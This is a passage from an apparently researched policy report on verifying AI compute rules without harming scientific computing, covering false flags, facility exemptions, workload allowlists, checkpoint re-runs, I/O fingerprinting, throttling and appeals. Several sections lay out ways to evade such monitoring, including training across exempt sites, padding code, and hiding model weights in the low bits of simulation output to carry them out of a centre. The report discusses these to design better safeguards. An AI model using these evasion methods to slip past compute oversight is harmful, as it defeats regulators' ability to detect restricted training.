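*H* is smaller than the harm of missing the run, because the regulator can still stop the run after the review. A nine-month run would complete less than 1 percent of its work during a two-day review. A simulation throttled to 1 percent of its speed would lose almost the whole two days. The case for throttling first is stronger when a run is about to finish, or when the developer could copy a partly trained model and continue elsewhere.

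The answer changes greatly with the base rate, as the table shows for the same 20,000 jobs and error rates, with no allowlist.

| Restricted jobs among 20,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct | Throttle first if waiting is worse than slowing by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 612 | 0.3% | 309 |
| 20 | 20 | 611 | 3% | 31 |
| 200 | 198 | 606 | 25% | 3.1 |
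| 2,000 | 1,978 | 551 | 78% | 0.3 |

Nobody knows the base rate of restricted training, because the monitoring scheme does not yet exist, and the rate would differ between groups of jobs. Restricted training might be fairly common among jobs using tens of thousands of accelerators and almost absent among those using 64. A regulator could therefore throttle the largest flagged jobs before review and leave the small ones running, which would protect most simulations without changing the detector. It could also refine its estimates by recording how many flags in each group were correct.

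The speed of review matters too. Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, modelled a company that must either investigate security alarms or reject the suspicious activity outright. The better policy also depended on how fast alarms accumulated and how fast staff could clear them, so a high cost of damage alone did not justify outright rejection. In the chip example, a regulator that hired four reviewers instead of eight would clear about 320 flags a month and add another 311 to its backlog each month. If it throttled flagged jobs until they were reviewed, many simulations would run slowly for months before anyone decided whether they had broken a rule. Something similar happened at the CIA, which at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. According to the National Research Council, the officers were in effect suspended, some of them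 for years.

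## Proposals to clear facilities and workloads in advance

A regulator could shorten a long queue of flagged jobs by clearing some chips, computing centres or programs in advance. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly for treaties or export controls. None focuses on scientific computing, so the consequences for scientists mostly have to be inferred.

### Exempting chips and small sites

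The simplest exemption covers whole types of chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting chips that aren't made for AI, and some that can run it but aren't meant for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards. Regulators would review the rules at least once a year, in case cheaper hardware became good enough to train dangerous models. The exemption would help a research group with a few gaming cards, but not a national supercomputing centre, which buys the same kinds of accelerator as an AI company.

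Developers could also exploit such an exemption. US export controls already leave out most consumer graphics cards, yet *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the research institute IAPS, describes these cards as potential substitutes for data-centre chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have linked large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

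An exemption could instead depend on the size of the site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would first exclude any site whose chips, judged by type and number, could not support a large training run. Inspectors could count the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their proposals to computing that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and think a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical. One of their reasons is privacy. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about the same computing power as 33 Nvidia H100s, so a rule that covered sites with only tens of accelerators would require checks on the owners of gaming computers too.

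The protein simulation described earlier, which runs on 256 chips for ten days, uses 61,440 chip-hours, far below Baker and colleagues' threshold. But the threshold applies to clusters as well as jobs, so a scientific centre with thousands of accelerators would have to account for its chips even if every job on them were small.

Governments could also exempt chips based on their design. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues explored this idea in a 2024 RAND working paper, whose subtitle refers to "Technical Solutions to Exempt Items" from two US export-control categories for advanced chips and computers. The abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, mentions threats such mechanisms might face and ways to protect them. O'Gara and colleagues credit the RAND paper with proposing offline licensing and the "fixed set", a group of chips that communicate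 quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Chips locked into small fixed sets would be of little use for frontier training, so a government could relax its export restrictions on them.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* takes a similar approach. It calls for certifying secure chips and making exporters report regularly on whether the chips still meet the terms.

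Scientists might find such a chip worse than a monitored one. If each fixed set held 128 chips, the protein simulation would span two sets and wait for the slow link between them at every time step. The restriction would apply whether or not anyone had flagged the job. Fixed sets also complicate repairs, because a replacement for a broken chip needs permission to join the set.

### What a registered scientific centre might have to accept

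Large scientific centres need an exemption that depends on who runs them. Precedents for approving an operator in advance include the "validated end users" in US export rules and the security safeguard plans that once accompanied supercomputer exports. The proposals for monitoring AI chips contain no terms for scientific centres, but a regulator could adapt their conditions for other operators. The table is inferred from those conditions.

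| What the centre might have to do | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| Disclose its owner, its location and the number and type of its chips | Baker and colleagues would require this kind of declaration for large clusters |
| Let inspectors count the chips and install cameras | Scher and Thiergart propose this to stop operators from moving or swapping chips |
| Keep a register of jobs and the chips they used | Scher and Thiergart propose it for data centres in general |
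| Allow confidential interviews with staff | Baker and colleagues propose it for AI developers and their suppliers |
| Limit fast connections to other centres | Scher and Thiergart propose limits for groups of chips |
| Report regularly and renew its registration | rebuilding.tech proposes regular reports from chip exporters |

Some of this information would be easy to provide, because centres often publish the size of their machines and their scheduling software already logs who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. Cameras, inspectors and interviews would be more of a burden, especially for a small university centre with few staff. If late renewal paperwork caused a centre's registration to lapse, all its jobs would lose their protection at once, so a sensible scheme would include a grace period.

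Registration would also have to specify what the centre gets in return. A regulator might stop collecting telemetry from the chips, or keep collecting it and promise not to throttle anything without asking the centre first. Under the second arrangement, a wrong flag would take up some staff time but would not interrupt the simulation.

### Training spread across exempt sites or hidden inside one

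The main objection to exempting small sites is that a developer could train one model across many of them. If the limit were 5,000 chips, a site of that size would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations at the rate assumed earlier of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. Twenty such sites could do it in a month if communication between them took no time. A much lower limit would not remove the problem, since 31 sites with only 256 chips each could finish in a year. Distributed training is slower than this in practice, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to improve and conclude that a treaty might require monitoring of even fairly small data centres.

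One reply is to count all the chips an organisation controls, wherever they are, as Baker and colleagues do when they define a large cluster. This would catch a company that split its chips among twenty warehouses, but not one that used twenty other companies as fronts, or a government that secretly directed its universities to work together.

Another reply is to limit the connections between sites. Sites that train copies of the same model have to combine their corrections. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. The table compares how long it would take to send that set and the results of a large simulation over each of two connections.

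| Data to send | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One set of corrections (200 gigabytes) | 27 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Simulation results (10 terabytes) | 22 hours | 13 minutes |

Training can require many thousands of exchanges, so the slower connection would make the ordinary method impractical. A scientist could wait a day for results, but a centre with hundreds of such users could not. Developers can also compress the corrections or exchange them less often, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices might be enough to smuggle the corrections between clusters.

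The effect of a network limit depends on where it applies. Scher and Thiergart would put it around groups of, for example, 128 chips, leaving enough capacity for a finished model to send out text but not for training across groups. They acknowledge that this might also rule out permitted work with images or video. It would also slow any simulation that needed more than one group. O'Gara and colleagues list the effect of network limits on other work as an open question. A limit around the whole centre would not slow simulations inside it, but it also would not restrict training that fitted inside.

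The biggest scientific supercomputers have tens of thousands of accelerators and could train a large model without outside help. Their managers would notice a very large run, because 10^26 operations would take 79 percent of a year's chip-hours at a centre with 10,000 chips. But a run of 10^25 operations would take only 8 percent, which could pass for a major research project.

The managers might also be complicit in a violation. Scher and Thiergart are mainly concerned with well-resourced governments that try to cheat on a treaty, and such a government may own the national laboratory. Exempting its laboratories would therefore exempt some of the most likely places to hide a violation. The exemption is easier to defend in domestic law, where the suspects are companies or individual users and the regulator has ordinary legal powers over the centre.

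Audits could make secret training riskier. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, partly because they need no new technology. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report secret training. But the researchers are unsure how well these measures would work against a small, loyal group of accomplices. A laboratory that does classified work is also already good at keeping projects separate.

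### Five options for work that is not AI

A regulator who won't trust the centre could examine its computing jobs instead. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues briefly discuss five options for dealing with non-AI work in AI data centres. They did not test the options or estimate their costs.

The operator could move the work to chips that are not specialised for AI, such as ordinary central processors. This would solve the regulator's problem but slow down the simulations, which centres buy accelerators to speed up. Alternatively, the operator could do the same task with a neural network, so that inspectors could check it as AI. Neural networks can replace parts of some simulations, but somebody has to train them first, often on the results of conventional simulations.

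The other three options require the regulator's cooperation. The regulator could use a verification procedure written for that kind of work, perhaps modelled on proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves snapshots during training and a checker re-runs some of the intervals between them. It could classify the job as non-AI from its code, how it moves data or the design of the cluster. Or, if the work is not sensitive, it could drop the elaborate confidentiality protections and inspect everything directly.

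Direct inspection suits open science best. Many researchers plan to publish their code and results anyway, so letting an inspector read them a few months early does little harm if they are kept private. Classification is quicker but can again flag jobs wrongly. A purpose-built procedure offers stronger evidence, but someone would have to write one for each kind of simulation. The appendix does not settle who would write these procedures, how accurate a classification should be, or what should happen to a job that suits none of the options.

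### Checking a declared simulation step by step

Baker and colleagues' other appendices describe most of the parts a declared-workload allowlist would need. Nobody appears to have combined them into a scheme for science, but the protein simulation shows how they might fit together.

Scientific users first describe the job. In Baker and colleagues' design, operators attach a formatted statement to each AI job, specifying whether it is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the model and the data. A statement for a simulation would need different details, which might include the program and its version, the input files, the number of chips, the expected running time and how often the program saves its state. Researchers already provide much of this when they apply for supercomputer time, though usually for a whole project rather than for each job.

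The centre can then identify the code by computing a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the program is the one on the list, but not what the program does, so someone has to examine it before listing it. For AI training, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring code in standard pieces, with one function to measure the model's error, another to calculate corrections and a third to apply them. Simulations have no common structure like this. A checker would need a template for each family of codes, or an AI model that could read unfamiliar code and find training hidden in it.

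When the job runs, the chips attest to what they are running. This relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would sign a record of each job and keep a count of the records, so the operator could not delete one without detection. Chips would also have to check one another's credentials, because an operator might connect unapproved chips to the cluster and exchange unrecorded data with them. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the security of current chips, and some centres might have to replace theirs.

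Separate instruments can check the chips' own records. Scher and Thiergart describe an inspector who measures power draw while reading the code, and later checks only that the power draw looks the same. This could work well for a simulation that repeats one calculation for ten days. But a different molecule or number of chips might need a new baseline, and Kimpson's experiment showed that a missing baseline can cause many false alarms.

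Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips or servers, would reveal much more than power readings do. A connection running at 100 gigabytes a second would carry 86 petabytes during the protein simulation, so a tap could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to show from such data that a cluster ran only the program its operator declared.

#### Re-running a sample

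The regulator can also repeat part of the job on a machine it trusts. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the intervals between selected pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, which are saved states of a simulation. If the protein simulation saved its state every hour, the regulator could re-run 12 of its 240 intervals, using 5 percent of the original computation. For a program that screens thousands of possible drugs, the regulator could repeat the analysis of a few chosen at random.

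A successful re-run shows that the declared program turns one saved state into the next, but not that the chips did this work during those ten days. The centre could have saved the results of an old simulation and submitted them while its chips trained a model. Baker and colleagues would counter this by making the results depend on a value that the checker supplies at the start. Molecular simulations often begin by giving the atoms random velocities, so a regulator could supply the random number that determines them.

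Honest work may also fail to match when it is re-run. Computers round off fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a simulation of moving atoms, these differences grow quickly, until two valid runs have the atoms in different places. Baker and colleagues' simplest remedy for AI inference is whole-number arithmetic, which many scientific codes could not adopt without a major rewrite. A checker could re-run very short intervals on identical chips, or compare averages such as temperature and energy. Averages would be less sensitive to rounding but easier to fake.

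Rival governments would have difficulty finding a machine they all trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report, describes a scheme that needs both special verification hardware and a data centre that all sides have verified, and suggests that serious efforts could make it possible within a few years. A domestic regulator would have an easier time because it could borrow computing time at another public supercomputing centre.

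#### Accounting for every chip-hour

Even if every declared job is genuine, a centre could exaggerate how long its jobs took and train a model in the spare time. Compute accounting compares the work that an operator declares with the chip-hours it had available. In one version, the checker calculates

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation).

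Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. To leave no room for cheating, the checker assumes that the operator was efficient, which could wrongly cast suspicion on scientists. If the protein simulation ran at 5 percent of peak speed and the checker assumed 40 percent, the declared work would explain only 7,680 of its 61,440 chip-hours, and the rest would look like time available for secret training.

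Baker and colleagues recognise that honest operators could fail this test. They suggest using realistic estimates of efficiency and helping operators to improve their code. For a simulation, the checker could also time a short run on the trusted machine and use the measured speed. But a cheat could slow the program by padding it with useless calculations, and the researchers think padding would be one of the harder tricks to detect. Scientists often write slow code for innocent reasons, such as lack of time to improve it, and a checker might struggle to distinguish it from padded code.

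Another version measures power and converts it into operations. The conversion depends on the kind of calculation, so the same reading may have several explanations. A third version counts the hours during which the chips' power or data traffic looked like the declared job. This would be fairer to slow programs because it doesn't penalise low utilisation, but an operator might be able to finish the declared job in fewer hours and imitate its pattern for the rest of the time.

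### Recording everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent design that avoids looking inside the cluster. A device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the regulator, while the operator would store the traffic itself. The regulator would later pick some hashes and demand the matching data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had changed the stored data, it would no longer match the hashes.

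The device also has to block secret messages. An operator could encode information in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers, so the device changes the timing and overwrites those parts. Light splitters in the optical cables let the operator confirm that the regulator receives only hashes. As a result, the two sides don't need to agree on a processor they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and they intend the design to work for sites with 100,000 accelerators or more.

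This could help scientific centres by letting researchers recompile their programs as often as they liked without having each version approved in advance. The source code and input files would already be in the record of what entered the centre, so a regulator with doubts about a job could ask for them afterwards.

The design prevents the secret removal of a trained model but not the secret training itself, and it relies on other systems to re-run jobs and judge whether they were legal. Cankaya and colleagues designed it around chatbot traffic, which is mostly short text, but scientific centres move enormous files. The operator would have to store all of that traffic for as long as the rules required.

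A user could also hide a model in a large file. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A simulation that produces 10 terabytes of four-byte numbers outputs 2.5 trillion of them. If rounding makes the last bit of each number unpredictable, the user could replace that bit with model data and carry out about 310 gigabytes, more than enough for the whole model. Re-running the simulation would detect this only if it reproduced the original results exactly.

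Cankaya and colleagues also explain why a regulator does not need to check everything. Each random check raises the chance of finding a false record, so 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand. Large training runs are easier to find because they use more chip time. A secret run of 10^25 operations would take 8 percent of the annual chip-hours at a centre with 10,000 chips. If the regulator chose moments at random from the centre's chip-hours for the year and re-ran the work declared for them, 37 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding the secret run, however many users the centre had.

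The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes false records and always matches honest ones. If 3 percent of honest re-runs failed to match, an honest centre would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one mismatch in 37 checks. A mismatch should therefore lead to further questions before anyone slows the centre's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to such ambiguous findings in escalating steps.

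### Where scientific practice strains an allowlist

Scientists change their programs often. A student might alter one line of a simulation, recompile it and run it again several times in a day, and each version would have a new hash. If a centre had 2,000 users and a tenth of them submitted one new version each day, even 15-minute reviews would take 50 hours of staff time a day. The centre could approve a research group's source code and build the program itself, but reviewers would still have to read each change or trust the group that made it.

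What a program computes can depend as much on its input as on its code. Many scientific packages read a script that determines what they calculate, and some can load code that the user supplies. An allowlist that included the Python interpreter, for example, would allow almost anything, because Python runs whatever program the user gives it. Listing approved inputs as well would prevent this, but researchers would then need new approval whenever they changed a simulation's settings.

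Simulations increasingly contain neural networks. A molecular simulation may use one to estimate the forces between atoms, and some programs retrain the network while they run. Scientific programs without a neural network can also resemble training. Some weather centres estimate the current state of the atmosphere by repeatedly adjusting a simulation's starting conditions so that its output better fits the observations, much as AI training adjusts the numbers in a model. A code check that looked for this kind of repeated adjustment would flag the weather programs too. The regulator could limit how much computing a listed program may use for adjustments, but this would require a way to measure it.

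Confidentiality rules can prevent a checker from re-running a job elsewhere. A hospital, for example, may let a centre analyse patients' genomes on condition that the data never leaves. Baker and colleagues discuss confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets a checker run an agreed test without seeing the data, and recommend that such tests reveal very little, perhaps only whether the operator passed. They also suggest short storage periods and letting the owners keep their own data until someone asks for it. These suggestions concern AI data, but they could also apply to patient records. Simulations pose a further difficulty because their saved states can be very large and a centre might normally delete them within weeks.

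Checking thousands of users individually would be expensive, but small jobs may need less scrutiny because AI training runs are so large. Baker and colleagues suggest that people who own only small amounts of data for AI inference could assert that it complied with the rules, with identity checks on a sample of them. A scientific centre could treat small jobs in the same way. If it exempted jobs of less than 1,000 chip-hours, a developer would need more than 69,000 of them to reach 10^26 operations. A centre that tracked each project's total and watched for groups of connected accounts would have a good chance of noticing such an attempt. The protein simulation, at 61,440 chip-hours, would still need a declaration.

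### Trusting an institution or a program

A facility exemption requires trust in the people who run the centre, while an allowlist requires trust in the methods for identifying programs. The drawbacks and failures of each approach result from that need for trust.

| Design | What the regulator trusts | Main costs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt chips or small sites | That exempt chips cannot combine for large training | Counting chips and revising the limits | A developer trains across many exempt sites |
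| Register a scientific centre | The centre's managers and whoever controls them | Inspections, records and renewals | Training goes unnoticed inside the centre, or a small centre cannot qualify |
| Allowlist declared workloads | Code checks, secure chips and re-runs | Reviewing new versions and running a trusted machine | Honest jobs fail to match, or training hides in a listed program |
| Record outside traffic | The physical boundary of the site and later checks | Storing the traffic and answering questions about it | A trained model leaves inside ordinary results |

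For most scientists, registering a computing centre would be much less trouble than allowlisting workloads. The centre would deal with the regulator about once a year, and researchers could keep changing their programs. However, a dishonest centre could use its exemption to train AI models for months without producing a single flag. An allowlist limits that danger, but researchers would run into problems every week, whenever a new version of a program or an unusual input did not match the list.

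A regulator could combine facility and workload clearance by letting registered centres keep their own allowlists. Centre staff already help users install programs and can ask them what a strange job is for, so they are better placed than an outside official to approve a new version. The regulator would then re-run a few dozen samples a year to check that the centre was approving programs honestly. Researchers at a new or small centre might still be worse off, because they would have to clear the same programs with the regulator one at a time until their centre qualified for registration.

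## Proposals for review, gradual throttling and appeal after a flag

However well a regulator clears facilities and programs in advance, detectors will still flag some simulations, such as a new code run at an unregistered centre. The steps between the flag and any restriction determine what happens to those jobs. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings, and several papers on programmable chip controls discuss who may order a restriction. All of these papers are about governing AI, so applying them to scientific users is mostly inference.

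### Responses to an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues describe responses for a state checking another's compliance with a treaty, but a domestic regulator could use them too. The mildest is to ask for clarification. They model this on the permanent commissions set up by some arms-control treaties, where experts from both sides discuss ambiguities as they arise. For scientific users, a similar body might be a standing group of engineers from the regulator and staff from supercomputing centers, so that questions about an unusual job go to someone who knows the machine.

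If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the regulator could investigate that organisation or building more intensively than would be practical everywhere, for example by re-running more jobs or interviewing more staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency sometimes responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a nuclear facility's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in the expense, because it gives operators a reason to do their part carefully. But a centre whose simulation looks like training cannot avoid the investigation by being careful.

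After a flag, the regulator could ask for more information than it would normally receive. Automated tests might ordinarily report only whether the operator had complied. In a disputed case, they could report more, or people could read the code, starting with the operator's own employees and moving to the regulator's inspectors if necessary. This order suits a centre that analyses patients' genomes, because its staff may already have permission to see the data.

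The regulator would require the operator to turn off some or all of its AI clusters as a precaution during the investigation only in extreme cases. Baker and colleagues also suggest imposing part of a penalty, or imposing it with some probability, so that nobody can carry out a large violation as a series of ambiguous small ones. This could be harsh on scientists, since a centre with an unusual mix of codes might be wrongly flagged many times a year. A fair scheme would not count flags that the regulator had investigated and cleared.

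### Who may order a restriction

Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They cite proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a secure processor sits between each accelerator and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof case. The processor can check what the accelerator does and block or throttle it. It accepts new rules only if a set number of authorised parties have signed them, so no government could impose a rule alone.

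This protects users from bad rules but may not protect them from bad decisions about their own jobs. To slow one flagged simulation, an authority needs power over particular chips, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls discretionary enforcement. The paper's main example is an operating licence, similar to the offline licensing described earlier. Refusing to renew a licence is more reliable than ordering a chip to stop, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the order.

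With licences, however, requiring more signatures can leave users less secure. If *n* parties can sign and a renewal needs *k* signatures, then

refusals needed to stop a chip = *n* − *k* + 1.

A scientific centre would be safest with a licence that any one of several parties could renew. With five parties, all five would have to refuse before the chip stopped. If the licence instead needed all five signatures, a single refusal would stop the chip. The paper considers both kinds of licence and favours neither. Requiring more signatures has the opposite effect on an order to throttle, because it makes the order harder to issue.

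Disagreement among the parties that approve rule updates could also stop a simulation that nobody had flagged. In the basic design from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), every approver must sign each update to the rules, and updates expire after a period such as three months. If the approvers could not agree on the next update, all the chips would lock down, and any approver could use that threat to extract concessions. The paper therefore proposes letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

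Another protection is a baseline set of rules to which a chip reverts when its licence or update expires. This "bill of rights" for computing would permit small clusters, as well as programs that authorities had signed as safe, including common simulations. A protein simulation on that list could continue while governments argued. But a baseline would be hard to build, because if it contained a loophole, nobody could reliably make users install a fix.

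Baker and colleagues describe a licensing arrangement in which a few of the operator's own chips would approve licences. The verifier would monitor all communication with those chips but could not veto a licence. A national laboratory could therefore keep its simulations running during a dispute with a foreign verifier. A dishonest government could also license its own violation, though the verifier would know about the licence.

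The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) warns that users at home and abroad would fear the US government unilaterally shutting down their clusters. Requiring signatures from several countries would answer much of that objection. In a purely domestic scheme, a second signature from a science agency or a court might do the same, but one from another office of the same regulator would not.

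### A sequence of steps from flag to suspension

The table combines these ideas into an escalation ladder. The deadlines, the consequences of missing them, and most of the choices about who decides are inferred.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | Deadline | If the deadline passes | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic second check | One flag | The regulator's software | 1 hour | The regulator questions the centre | Inferred |
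| Question to the centre | A flag that the second check has not cleared | A duty engineer | 2 days | The regulator asks for job records | Baker and colleagues |
| Review of job records | A missing or doubtful answer | A trained reviewer | 3 days | If the regulator is late, the flag lapses; if the centre is late, inspection follows | Adapted from export-control audits |
| Confidential inspection | Records that do not fit the declared job | A senior official | 10 days | If the regulator is late, the job continues; if the centre refuses access, that is a violation in itself | Baker and colleagues |
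| Partial throttling | Evidence beyond telemetry that restricted training is likely | Two separate bodies | 7 days | Full speed returns unless both bodies renew the order | Ma and Forzani |
| Suspension | Strong evidence of a violation, or an imminent danger | Two separate bodies, then a judge | 3 days | The job resumes unless the judge approves | Baker and colleagues |

The four steps before throttling take up to about 15 days. A nine-month training run would complete 5 to 6 percent of its work in that time, while a week-long simulation would finish before the inspection did. If the danger were imminent, the two bodies could go straight to suspension.

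#### The second check and the question

The second check should use different readings than the first, for the reasons given earlier. It should also test the regulator's own records, because missing recordings caused false alarms in Kimpson's experiment.

Making the detector less sensitive to clear such a flag could cause it to miss hidden training. In one test, Kimpson used recordings of an idle chip to set the alarm threshold but not to train the detector. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. A regulator that confirms that a simulation was wrongly flagged should retrain the detector on recordings of that simulation, then check that it still catches training.

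#### Job records

Records can sometimes clear a job without anyone reading its code. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which US export officials or accredited auditors check how much computing each cloud customer has used. The auditors would consult allocation logs, billing records and usage data, and calculate

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators.

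Even if all 256 chips each ran at a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second for the full ten days, the protein simulation would use only one 450th of 10^26 operations. To rule out a larger run split into pieces, the reviewer would have to add up the user's other jobs, including those at other centres. Under the audit proposal, cloud providers would share information for the same reason.

Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator needs to show only that the computing it cannot explain is too little for a violation, so the reviewer does not have to account for every hour of chip time. This would help a centre that had lost a few old log files.

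#### Partial throttling

Ma and Forzani argue for a response proportional to the uncertainty of the threat. Slowing a suspicious job gives investigators time to examine it, whereas shutting down the chip also stops harmless work. But a mild slowdown delays the job only slightly. A restricted run slowed by 20 percent during a ten-day inspection still completes eight days' work.

In the simplest case, partial throttling is never the best choice. Let *x* be the share of speed that the regulator takes away. As before, *c* is the chance that the flag is correct, *H* the harm of letting a restricted run continue at full speed during the review, and *S* the cost of stopping a legitimate job for that time. If both harms are proportional to speed, then

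expected cost = (1 − *x*) × *c* × *H* + *x* × (1 − *c*) × *S*.

This is linear in *x*, so the least harmful option is either to leave the job alone or to stop it completely, unless the two do equal harm. Partial throttling makes sense when the harms are not proportional to *x*. For example, a 20 percent slowdown may do almost no harm to a simulation due in a month, but a slowdown that makes it miss the deadline may do a great deal.

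Other partial restrictions might separate AI from science better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its technical body restrict the numerical precision of chip operations to distinguish AI from other work. AI training mostly uses 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many climate and fluid dynamics codes use 64-bit numbers. If the regulator disabled only low-precision arithmetic on a flagged job, those codes would keep their speed, although simulations that mix precisions could slow down.

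A regulator could also apply Scher and Thiergart's network limits temporarily. A limit around the protein simulation's 256 chips would not affect the links between them, so the simulation would run at full speed during the review.

### Throttling first or reviewing first

Whether review or throttling should come first depends on the job as well as on the chance that the flag is correct. Suppose a review takes two days and throttling cuts speed by 80 percent. A week-long simulation throttled for those two days would finish 1.6 days late. That delay may be tolerable, but if the centre's scheduling software ends every job after seven days, the simulation would stop before it finished.

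A daily weather forecast would fare much worse. A run that normally takes two hours would take ten, and the forecast might arrive after the weather it was meant to predict. A review that cleared the job two days later could not restore the missed forecasts. Reviewing the job before throttling it would carry very little risk, because at the rate assumed earlier for each chip, a secret training run that used 1,000 chips for two hours a day would need 95 years to reach 10^26 operations.

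If a job regularly saves its state, pausing it may be better than throttling it. Slowing the protein simulation by 80 percent during a two-day review would waste about 9,800 of the 12,288 chip-hours available on its 256 chips. If the centre paused it instead, other researchers could use the chips. A job that saved its state every hour would lose at most an hour's calculation, though it would finish at least two days late. AI training runs save their state too, so a regulator that suspected a real violation might require the centre to keep the saved files on site until the review ended.

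#### How one slow chip delays the rest

A short calculation shows how much a few throttled chips can delay a whole simulation. If all the chips must finish one time step before any of them starts the next, then

time per step = calculation time on the slowest chip + time to exchange results.

Suppose each step takes 8 milliseconds of calculation and 2 of data exchange. If a regulator slows one of the 256 chips to a fifth of its speed, that chip needs 40 milliseconds for its calculation and the whole step takes 42, most of which the other 255 chips spend waiting. The simulation takes 4.2 times as long, although the chips have lost only 0.3 percent of their combined computing power.

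When chips exchange results only with their neighbours, the delay from a throttled chip spreads outwards over several steps. If the program adds up a total across all the chips, such as the energy of the simulated system, the delay reaches every chip at once. The waiting also changes the power pattern of the unthrottled chips, so it might no longer match the inspectors' recordings and set off new alarms.

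A few programs automatically move work away from slow chips, and a program that screens possible drugs can give each chip different compounds, so one slow chip delays only its own share. For other programs, a regulator should decide how much to slow the whole job and not treat slowing a few chips as a mild first step.

### Whether reviewers correct the detector

Human review protects scientists only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the detector. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer missed events it failed to report and followed its wrong advice when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

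Experts can make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

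If chip reviewers cleared only 45.5 percent of the 611 wrong flags in the earlier example, they would uphold about 333, compared with 31 for reviewers who were right 95 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, since reading mammograms is a very different task. Most of the suggestions in the mammogram experiment were right, but nearly all the flags in the example are wrong, so reviewers might instead start ignoring them, like the plant operators mentioned earlier.

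A regulator could guard against both tendencies by having reviewers record their own judgement of a job before they see the detector's score. It could also slip in simulations and restricted training jobs whose correct classification is already known, to measure how often reviewers mistake one for the other.

### What an appeal needs

An appeal does little good if the restriction is irreversible. Petrie and colleagues propose chips that would permanently disable themselves if their sensors detected tampering, so one of their design goals is a tolerable rate of false tampering alarms. For ordinary rule violations, they propose controls that do no lasting damage. A disputed workload flag should lead only to controls of this second kind.

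The centre must also know when someone has restricted its chips, or staff might mistake a throttled accelerator for a faulty or overheated one and spend days replacing parts. A usable notice would identify the job, the rule, the restriction, the date it ends and the deadline for an appeal. A cryptographic signature could prove who approved the restriction. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that it is much harder to prove that someone did not sign something, because doing so would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key. An appeal body could therefore easily confirm a restriction order but might struggle to rule out a secret one.

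#### Reasons and an independent decision

Users can answer an accusation without knowing how the detector works, but they need to be told more than a probability of training, such as 0.83. The regulator could tell them which hours it considers suspicious, which kind of reading caused concern, what sort of training it suspects, and what evidence would clear the job. For the protein simulation, the regulator might cite steady high power and regular communication between chips over three days, and the researchers could respond with their input files, saved states and output.

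The appeal body would need access to more information than the user has. It could examine the detector in confidence and run it on simulations similar to the user's to see how often it was wrong. Its members should not work for the official who ordered the restriction, and at least one should understand scientific computing. An appeal would still be needed even if several parties had approved the restriction beforehand, because they may all have relied on the same file and heard only the regulator's account.

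#### Relief during the appeal

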